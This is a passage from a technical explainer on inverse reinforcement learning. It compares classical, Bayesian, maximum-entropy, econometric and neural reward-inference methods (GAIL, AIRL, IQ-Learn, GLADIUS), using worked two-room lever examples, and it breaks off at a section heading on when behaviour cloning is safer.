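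The algorithm uses each reward guess only to find the next policy. When the loop stops in this last example, the best weights are either zero or equal for both rooms, so we can't tell from them which room the expert prefers. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

In return, they can bound how much data and computation the method needs. With k features, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ. The two rooms need about 7,000 demonstrations for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This worst-case figure would be the same for a building with a million rooms if two features described them all. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the extra loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in approximating that reward. Reward estimates are more sensitive to such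 errors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a misspecified model can bias them and invalidate conclusions about other conditions.

### Keeping a probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL starts with a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one at the outset. In Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this distribution, called the prior, expresses what the learner believes before seeing the expert. A uniform prior makes all rewards within some limits equally likely. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. For tasks with a few goal states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at both the low and the high end.

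The likelihood describes how probable the expert's actions would be under a given reward R:

P(a|s,R) = exp(α Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s,b))

Here Q\* is the Q-function of the perfectly optimal policy for R, and α measures confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The formula resembles the soft-optimal policy, but that policy uses the Q-values of an agent that will keep choosing at random. The Bayesian expert may choose a suboptimal action now, but it values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. With α = 1 and the true rewards, the Bayesian expert presses right in A with probability 0.62 and left in B with probability 0.82, compared with 0.59 and 0.79 for the soft-optimal expert.

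The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of all the observed actions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the prior fixes the reward at 0 for every action except left in B, and treats −1, 0 and 1 as equally likely rewards for left in B. The learner then observes the expert press left three times and right once in B.

| Reward for left in B | Probability of pressing left | Likelihood of the four choices | Posterior |
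|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 0.57 |

A reward of 1 is the most probable, but a learner that reported only this would leave out the 43 per cent chance that it is wrong. The method also still works despite the single right press, whereas it would fail if the learner assumed a perfect expert. Anyone who needs one number can choose it to suit the purpose. The posterior mean, here 0.48, minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error.

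The mean is also the right reward to plan with. The value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean has the lowest expected loss. In the example, this policy goes to B and presses left.

Ramachandran and Amir also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. When the expert is optimal and the learner knows the full policy, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Its penalty on large rewards is equivalent to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because posteriors in IRL often have several peaks, and the highest one may not be typical.

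More data can't reduce the posterior to a single peak, because two rewards that differ only by potential shaping give every action the same likelihood. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, so only the prior can favour one over the other. The posterior still includes both rewards, though.

There is usually no formula for the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with PolicyWalk, a random walk over a grid of rewards. At each step, the algorithm proposes a neighbouring reward and moves there with a probability that depends on how the two rewards' posterior probabilities compare. It also stores the optimal policy for the current reward. If that policy is not optimal for the proposed reward, a few rounds of planning are usually enough to update it.

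In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less value. The experts were a learner that had not quite converged and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither was perfectly optimal, so the comparison favoured this method, which allows for mistakes.

### Assuming as little as possible

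Many behaviours can meet Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner's feature expectations match the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using a rule from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 for the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. Any other distribution would favour some paths without support from the data.

Take first a world without chance, where the agent's actions fully determine its path ζ. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along the path and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to choose path probabilities P(ζ) that maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier θ for each feature and another, η, for the total probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

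−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The multipliers entered as a device for enforcing the constraints, but they act as reward weights. Paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

To find θ, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstrated path is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of f(ζ) under the model. The gradient is therefore

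f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up. At the maximum the two counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. In a world without chance the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

Ziebart and colleagues use an example with three equally good routes to show how the maximum-entropy model differs from the Bayesian one. Two of the routes share their first road and then divide. In the Bayesian model, the driver chooses between two first roads of equal value and takes each one half the time, so the separate route gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because its soft value function adds log 2 to the value of the shared road for the two good routes that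 follow it. The drawback is that the probabilities depend on how finely the map divides the routes. If the shared road split into ten almost identical lanes, the model would predict ten drivers on it for every one on the separate route.

### Separating choice from luck

When actions have random results, a path's probability depends partly on luck. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues approximated this probability by multiplying exp(θ·f(ζ)) by the transition probabilities along the path, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. An action's probability is then proportional to the average exponentiated reward of the paths that may follow it.

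That average gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both pay 1 on average, so a soft-optimal expert presses each half of the time. In the 2008 model, the safe lever has a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and the gamble has 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(2) ≈ 4.19, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 61 per cent of the time. If a learner using this model knew what the gamble paid and saw the expert press both levers equally often, it would conclude that the safe lever pays 1.43.

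Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this risk-seeking bias to the entropy of whole paths, which counts the randomness of the world along with that of the expert. Ziebart's group replaced it in 2010 with causal entropy:

E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the expert's choices, each given the state the expert has reached. Maximising it while matching feature counts produces the soft-optimal policy and the soft Bellman equation. The equation averages the values of possible next states before exponentiating, so the modelled expert can't act as if it controlled the outcomes of random transitions.

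The gradient keeps the same form. A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). If the learner discounts the log-probabilities of later decisions in the same way as later rewards and sums them over a whole demonstration, all the V terms except the first cancel on average. The expected sum is then the expert's expected discounted reward minus V at the start, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the expert's discounted feature counts minus the model's.

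### One gradient step in the two rooms

Suppose three of the four lever presses are known to give zero reward, and the learner has to find θ, the reward for pressing left in B. The only feature is whether the agent has just pressed left in B. When the soft-optimal expert starts in B, its average discounted count of these presses is 1.41.

The learner first guesses θ = 0, which makes the model press levers at random and press left in B only 0.75 times. The gradient is 1.41 − 0.75 = 0.66, so a step size of 1 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.66. The learner must then solve the soft Bellman equation again for the new reward and recompute the model's count, which rises to 1.18. The next step adds 0.23 and brings the estimate to 0.88. A third step takes it to 0.96, and it continues towards the true value of 1.

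The method finds the right answer here because the learner was given the other three rewards. If all four are unknown, the first step changes them as follows, and repeated small steps lead to the values in the last column.

| Room and lever | Expert's count | Model's count | First step | Final estimate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 | 0 |
| A, right | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.1 | 0 |
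| B, left | 1.41 | 0.75 | +0.66 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B, right | 0.36 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.4 | 0 |

The final estimate is a shaped version of the true reward and gives the same behaviour. Shaping doesn't change the likelihood, so the gradient has no component in a shaping direction. A search that starts from zero therefore ends at the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares, while one that starts elsewhere can end at a different reward. The entropy principle selects a unique policy, but not a unique reward unless the features rule out shaping. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for econirl, a software package for these methods, accordingly limits the claim of reward recovery to the features supplied and the normalisation used.

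### The same model in economics

Econometricians already had this model when Ziebart and colleagues derived it. In dynamic discrete choice, hidden shocks to the rewards replace the entropy bonus, and the decision-maker takes the action with the largest sum of Q-value and shock. If the shocks follow independent Gumbel distributions with unit scale, the chance that every sum is below x is a product of terms exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a)))), one for each action, leaving aside a constant that sets the mean of the shocks to zero. Kang multiplies these out to get exp(−exp(−x) Σₐ exp Q(s,a)). The largest sum therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), the soft value function.

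The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the shocks. A decision-maker usually takes an unlikely action only when a large shock favours it, and the average shock for a chosen action is −log π(a|s). In room B this is 1.58 for pressing right, which is rare, and 0.23 for pressing left. Weighting these by how often the expert takes each action gives 0.51, the entropy of the expert's choice in B. The bonus therefore equals the average shock, which is the part of the reward that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust find the economic reading more natural, since it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

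In his 1987 study of bus engines, Rust estimated such a model with the nested fixed-point method. An outer loop adjusts the reward parameters to make the observed choices more likely, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each set of parameters tried. This is the same kind of maximum-likelihood estimation as maximum causal entropy IRL, and it chooses a reward in the same way.

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. Their method first estimates the choice probabilities, for example by counting how often people choose each action in each state. The difference between two actions' log probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values: log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). The probabilities also describe how the decision-maker will behave in future, so the learner can calculate what follows each action without working out the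 best plan.

With θ again as the one unknown reward, pressing left in B leads to 1.70 discounted presses of that lever on average, counting the first, while pressing right leads to 0.26. Pressing left also leads to 0.09 less in future shocks. The gap between the two Q-values is therefore 1.44θ − 0.09. The observed probabilities give a gap of 1.35, so the learner can conclude that θ = 1 without trying out other rewards.

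The shortcut is less accurate when data are scarce, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward. If the expert never pressed right in B, simple counting would give that action a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira combined the two approaches in 2002. Their procedure estimates the reward as Hotz and Miller do, uses it to improve the choice probabilities, and repeats. According to Rawat and Rust, if the procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested method, usually with less computation.

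### The cost of planning inside every update

Most of these methods have to solve an ordinary planning problem each time they change their guess about the reward.

| Method | Problem to solve | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, known policy | A linear programme | Once |
| Abbeel and Ng | The optimal policy for the guessed reward | Every loop |
| Bayesian IRL with PolicyWalk | The optimal Q-function for the proposed reward | Every step of the walk |
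| Maximum causal entropy | The soft Bellman equation, then expected feature counts | Every gradient step |
| Nested fixed point | The soft Bellman equation | Every trial reward |
| Hotz and Miller | Linear equations for the estimated policy | Once, with one system per feature and one for the shocks |

Each of these takes a fraction of a second in the two rooms. In larger problems, applying the Bellman equation repeatedly can be slow, especially when the discount factor is close to 1. With Rust's factor of 0.9999 for the buses, it can take about 23,000 rounds to cut the error to a tenth. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but the number of operations in each grows with the cube of the number of states. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions for each has a million states, so a single round could take around 10¹⁸ operations unless the problem has some structure to exploit. The work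 of solving Hotz and Miller's linear equations grows in the same way, but the learner has to solve them only once.

This is why the classical maximum-entropy algorithm suits only small, discrete problems with known transitions, as *A Survey of Maximum Entropy-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Economists are still working on the same bottleneck. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop by reformulating the Bellman equation and reportedly runs up to a thousand times faster.

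Computing a reward from a Q-function, using r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], takes much less computation than planning, which computes a Q-function from a reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore moves through possible Q-values and computes the reward that each implies. Each step is much simpler than in PolicyWalk, and the method scales better on discrete problems and also handles continuous ones.

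## How are rewards inferred with neural networks?

The classical methods don't suit a robot that works from joint angles or camera images, because it has no obvious list of features and no known transition probabilities. Around 2016, researchers began replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable weights, and exact planning with samples. These methods handle much larger problems, but some don't return a reward.

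### Estimating the normaliser from samples

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a path ζ is exp(R(ζ))/Z, where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path. The normaliser Z adds up exp(R) over every possible path, which a computer can do exactly only in small problems. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ)

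Here q(ζ) is the probability of drawing path ζ. Dividing by it corrects for drawing some paths more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. In the two rooms, an agent that starts in B and presses two levers can follow four paths, with total rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, so Z = e² + e + 1 + 1 ≈ 12.1. If the learner draws all four paths equally often, a single sample gives an estimate of 29.6, 10.9, 4 or 4, which is correct only on average. If it draws each path in proportion to exp(R), every sample gives exactly 12.1. The best sampler is therefore the soft-optimal behaviour for the current reward, which is what planning would have produced.

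Guided cost learning approaches this sampler gradually:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting paths to a pool.
2. Update the reward network, using the whole pool to estimate Z.
3. Improve the controller a little for the new reward, and go back to step 1.

The classical methods solved a planning problem for each reward update. This method instead updates the reward while searching for a good policy, so it never has to solve a planning problem completely. The gradient has the same form as before. It raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the weighted samples.

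Finn and colleagues found that with small batches they also had to add the demonstrations to the pool. Otherwise the network can raise the reward of a demonstrated path without limit, because no sample in the estimate of Z offsets the increase. They tested the method in simulation and on two real manipulation tasks, including placing a dish gently in a rack. The method returns both a reward and a controller. They suggest keeping the controller when a task is too complex to learn a good general reward from a few demonstrations.

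A neural network can represent far more reward functions than a short list of features can, so more reward functions fit the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to favour some of these over others, but the penalties don't remove the ambiguity that potential shaping causes.

### Matching the expert without a reward

Someone who only wants a machine to act like the expert may not need a reward at all. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives the policy that results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on the inferred reward. The result depends on the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For the soft-optimal expert starting in B, these are the counts that the maximum-entropy learner matched in the two rooms. The policy can be recovered from these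 counts. For example, dividing 1.405 left presses by 1.770 visits to B gives a 0.79 probability of pressing left there.

If the reward can be any function of the state and action, each pair has its own weight, so matching the expert's feature counts means matching every one of these numbers. Ho and Ermon prove that IRL followed by reinforcement learning then returns a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. If IRL also includes a penalty ψ on the reward, the result is the policy that minimises

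ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and H(π) is the causal entropy. The function ψ\*, the convex conjugate of ψ, acts as a distance between the two measures. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, for example, corresponds to a penalty that forbids any reward other than a weighted sum of the chosen features, with weights of limited size. A learner can minimise such a distance directly and skip the reward.

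Exact matching is a poor goal when demonstrations are few, because the expert's count is zero for nearly every state and action in a large problem. Ho and Ermon instead penalised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert and the learner, which measures how well a classifier could tell their states and actions apart. Their method, GAIL, therefore trains a classifier, or discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the expert. GAIL alternates between training the discriminator and training the learner's policy network, whose reward is −log(1 − D(s,a)). The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another classifies them as real or generated.

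The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Against a learner that starts in B and presses levers at random, this is 0.65 for left in B, 0.33 for right in B, 0.28 for left in A and 0.35 for right in A. The learner therefore begins to press left in B more often. As its counts approach the expert's, all four outputs move towards one half. Once the counts match, every lever gives the same reward, log 2 (about 0.69), so all policies are equally good under it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Stopping training early doesn't help much, because the discriminator then compares the expert with a half-trained learner.

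GAIL worked well as a way of copying behaviour. On nine simulated control tasks, it beat behaviour cloning in almost every case. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one simple reaching task. GAIL's main drawback is that it has to practise, and it needed about as many trial runs as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

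### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

Fu and colleagues kept the adversarial training but changed the discriminator so that something useful remains at the end. In their method, AIRL, it has the form

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a trained function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Maximising its sum is the same as maximising the total of f plus an entropy bonus, so f plays the part of the reward.

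When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere. With this formula, exp f then equals π(a|s), so f is the log of the expert's action probability. For a soft-optimal expert, this equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. In the two rooms, f is −0.88 for left and −0.53 for right in A, and −0.23 for left and −1.58 for right in B.

The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, since it is the true reward with −V as the shaping potential. But as Kang notes, it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, and it can fail in the same way the behaviour clone did. If someone rewires both rooms so that left moves the agent and right keeps it in place, an agent that starts in A and maximises the advantage presses right forever and earns nothing.

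To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues restrict f to

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

with one network for g, the intended reward, and another for h, a potential. The hope is that h will absorb the value function and leave the true reward in g. Kang gives a short proof of when this works. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state and each action has one certain result. Then the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting f equal to this and writing Δ for h − V gives

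g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach in one step from s. From room A the agent can reach both rooms, so Δ is some constant c, and g differs from r only by the constant (1 − γ)c.

The proof needs four conditions:

- Both the true reward and g depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, any h fits equally well, because g can make up the difference.
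- The dynamics are deterministic. The advantage is a single number for each state and action, but with random transitions h(s′) changes with the outcome, so f may be unable to match it. Using the average of h(s′) instead removes the mismatch, but the split is then unique only if no non-constant potential has the same average for every action in each state.
- Shared predecessors link all the states, and every state occurs both before and after some transition. The knight on the chessboard fails this condition because it can never reach a white and a black square from the same place.
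- Training reaches an exact equilibrium, with the learner matching the expert and a discriminator flexible enough to output one half everywhere.

The lever expert does not meet the first condition because its reward depends on the lever. With deterministic dynamics, knowing the reward of one action in each state would be enough instead, because the advantage could then be used in the anchor-action calculation.

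Fu and colleagues tested transfer with a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. With a state-only reward from AIRL, the damaged ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59.

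The restriction may also make AIRL worse at reproducing the original behaviour. On a running task called half-cheetah, with no change to the environment, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840, close to the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version, whose reward can transfer, scored 892.

### From Q-functions to rewards

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network's target moves whenever the other one changes. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace the two networks with a single Q-function that determines both the policy and the reward. Their starting point is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, which Inverse Preference Learning also uses. For a policy π, this is the inverse Bellman operator:

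(𝒯Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) (Q(s,a) − log π(a|s))

V(s) is the average Q-value in a state plus the entropy of the policy there. If π is the soft-optimal policy for Q, this is the familiar log of a sum of exponentials. The operator correctly recovers the rewards in the two rooms:

| Room and lever | Soft-optimal Q | Discounted value of the next room | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
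| A, left | 0.88 | 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 | 0 |
| A, right | 1.23 | 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23 | 0 |
| B, left | 2.23 | 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23 | 1 |
| B, right | 0.88 | 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 | 0 |

For a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. The formula gives a single reward for each Q-function. Each reward also has at least one Q-function, which the learner can find by solving the Bellman equation for that policy. To see that it has only one, suppose Q₁ and Q₂ imply the same reward. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the entropy terms, so the difference d = Q₁ − Q₂ satisfies d(s,a) = γ E[d(s′,a′)], where a′ is the policy's next action. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so the largest absolute difference is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero.

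This holds only if the policy stays fixed. If we keep the Q-values in the table but assume the agent presses levers at random, the implied rewards become 0.01, 0.11, 1.11 and 0.01.

### Turning a game into one optimisation

Maximum-entropy IRL is a game between a reward and a policy. The learner looks for the reward r that maximises

min over π of E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The expert should score higher under the reward than the best alternative policy, with ψ again penalising some rewards. Finding the best alternative for each reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

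Garg and colleagues replace r with the reward that Q implies. The alternative policy's discounted reward plus its entropy is, by definition, its value at the starting state s₀. Leaving out the penalty for now, the objective becomes

E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)].

The policy now enters the objective only through V, which always has a minus sign in front of it. The policy that minimises the objective therefore makes V as large as possible in every state. For a given Q, this is the soft-optimal policy, and V becomes the log of the sum of the exponentials of Q over actions. Substituting this expression for V removes the inner minimisation over policies, so the learner only has to maximise over Q.

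The same shortcut doesn't work with rewards, because finding the best policy for a reward takes planning, while finding it for a Q-function takes one line of arithmetic. The new objective is also concave in Q, so any local maximum is a global one. Garg and colleagues prove that it stays concave with suitable penalties, and that its solution gives the same policy and reward as the original game. With a neural network, the objective is no longer concave in the network's weights, but training still optimises one objective instead of two opposing ones.

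For discrete actions, the method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to standard soft Q-learning. With continuous actions, the sum over exponentials becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. The learner therefore trains a separate policy network to approximate the soft-optimal policy, alternating between updates to Q and updates to the policy. Unlike in GAIL, improving the policy for a fixed Q doesn't work against the Q update.

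### What the penalty decides

Kang derives a simpler form of the objective without the penalty. The discounted sum of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) along a path is V(s₀), because the later values cancel, as they do in the maximum-entropy gradient. The objective therefore equals the expert's expected sum of γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)). Since Q − V is the log-probability of the action, this is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's choices, which behaviour cloning also maximises.

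The likelihood is the same for every shaped version of a reward, so only the penalty can favour one over another. A common choice is the average squared reward over the expert's states and actions. With a very weak penalty of this kind and perfect knowledge of the lever expert, the result depends on where the expert starts:

| Room and lever | True reward | Implied reward, expert starts in B | Implied reward, expert starts in A |
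|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| A, right | 0 | −0.70 | 0.02 |
| B, left | 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| B, right | 0 | −0.70 | −0.82 |

The expert has the same reward and policy in both cases. Starting in B happens to give the true reward minus a constant. Starting in A changes how often the expert visits each room, and the penalty then favours a different shaped reward.

IQ-Learn is nevertheless a strong imitation method. From a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping robot, its implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The penalty can therefore pick a reward close to the true one, but this result doesn't show that it will on other tasks. Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so don't transfer easily to other environments.

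### Working from a fixed log

Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL all have to run their policies in the environment during training. A hospital can't let a half-trained policy treat patients, so the learner must work offline there, from existing records. IQ-Learn has an offline version that trains on the expert's transitions alone. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recorded transitions to build a model of the environment, then uses that model to infer the reward.

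Their method first fits transition probabilities to the logged data. It then looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy, in the fitted model, makes the expert's actions most likely. This is the same maximum-likelihood problem that Rust solved for the bus engines, with two changes. First, the method penalizes actions whose results the model predicts with little certainty, which discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the model. Second, the algorithm alternates between single updates to the reward and the policy, so it doesn't solve the whole planning problem for each reward.

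Errors in the fitted model can become errors in the reward. Suppose the learner is given the correct reward of 0 for pressing right in both rooms, but in its fitted model, pressing right in A wrongly works only half the time. The expert presses right there 59 per cent of the time, which is more often than the true rewards would predict if right were that unreliable. The anchor-action calculation therefore gives left in A a reward of −0.14 instead of 0, and left in B a reward of 0.93 instead of 1.

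Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in the likelihood depends on the model's accuracy only for states and actions that the expert visits, so the log only needs to cover those. Within that region, their bound on the number of transitions needed grows with the number of state–action pairs multiplied by the number of states. They show that the algorithm approximately finds the best reward when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the log covers the expert's behaviour well enough. For neural networks, they prove only that the algorithm settles near a point where the gradient is zero.

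### One next state is not enough

Another approach is to skip the transition model and make Q satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. The equation contains an average over next states, and the log of a large problem usually has only one next state for each state and action. Using that one as a stand-in for the average introduces a bias:

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′))

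The learner can measure the left-hand side, but it should minimise the first term on the right. The second term is the variance due to chance.

When transitions are random, a squared error computed from sampled next states is biased, and the squared penalty in IQ-Learn has this bias. Suppose pulling a lever gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 1.76 or one with value 2.46. With γ = 0.5, the correct Q-value is 1.06, but the two possible samples give targets of 0.88 and 1.23. The squared error is 0.03 either way, even though Q is correct. The learner can reduce this error by moving the values of the two states closer together, which makes them wrong. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

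In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) correct the squared error by training a second function, m(s,a), to predict V(s′) from the state and action. Ordinary regression can train m without estimating the transition probabilities, because the best prediction under squared error is the average. The learner then subtracts γ²(V(s′) − m(s,a))² from the squared error. In the example, m is 2.11 and the correction is 0.03 for both outcomes, which leaves an error of zero.

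Their algorithm, GLADIUS, minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which fixes the differences between Q-values within each state. The second is the corrected Bellman error, evaluated only for the anchor action, whose reward the learner already knows. This fixes the overall level of the Q-values in each state, which the likelihood leaves open. The reward of every other action then follows from the inverse Bellman operator, with m in place of the average:

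r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ m(s,a)

The method matched or beat existing ones in tests on simulated bus-engine data, including a version with a very large state space. Kang and colleagues prove that it converges to the correct Q-function, with a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. Kang explains that this condition holds for linear models with sufficiently varied features and for very wide neural networks, so the proof doesn't cover every network. The result also depends on the anchor being correct.

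| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | Trial runs | A policy and a reward that may include shaping |
| GAIL | Trial runs | A policy |
| AIRL, unrestricted | Trial runs | A policy and an advantage |
| AIRL, state-only | Trial runs | A policy and, under the four conditions, the reward up to a constant |
| IQ-Learn | Nothing offline, trial runs online | A policy and a shaped reward that depends on the penalty |
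| Offline maximum likelihood | Recorded transitions | A policy and a reward that may include shaping and model error |
| GLADIUS | The reward of one action in each state | A policy and the reward, if the anchor is right |

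## When does inferring a reward work better than copying the expert?

Behaviour cloning is easier to use than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it needs only demonstrations, not access to the environment (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues give three reasons to infer a reward anyway in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023). First, only a small share of all possible policies are nearly optimal for some plausible reward, so the learner has fewer to choose from. Second, one reward can serve many related problems, such as trips to different destinations. Third, IRL methods that practise in the environment let the learner see where its own mistakes lead.

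### How small mistakes add up

A policy trained to copy the expert learns what the expert did in the states the expert visited. If it makes a mistake, it may reach a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a task pays 1 for each of H steps, the clone goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and its first mistake ends all further pay. A mistake at the first step costs H, one at the second step costs H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

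ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task length. With ε = 0.001, the clone loses about 4.9 on a task of 100 steps and 18.8 on one of 200. If it could always recover at the next step, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general bound in 2010. As *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates it, an error rate of ε on the expert's states can cost the clone on the order of εH².

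One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what to do in each state it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that DAgger's loss grows in proportion to μH, where H is the task length and μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. The loss grows only in proportion to H if the expert can always recover with little loss. But when a single mistake is fatal, μ can be as large as H, and DAgger has no advantage.

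IRL can get a similar benefit without further help from the expert. The learner runs its own policy and compares the results with the demonstrations, so it trains on the states it actually reaches. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three parallel lanes, where a robot earns a reward of 1 per step in the top or middle lane and nothing in the bottom one. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner has a 10 per cent chance of slipping down a lane at its second step and goes straight after that. A clone copies the expert's first move and goes straight, so over 100 steps it loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average. A learner that practises can discover the slip and move up first, so that slipping only takes it back to the middle. This works only if its candidate rewards treat the top and middle lanes alike, because the expert never enters the top lane and the demonstrations therefore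 can't show that it is rewarded.

GAIL, AIRL and guided cost learning get this protection from trial runs, and the classical maximum-entropy methods get it from known transition probabilities. An IRL method that uses only the expert's data has neither source of protection.

### When cloning is safer, and when it is worse

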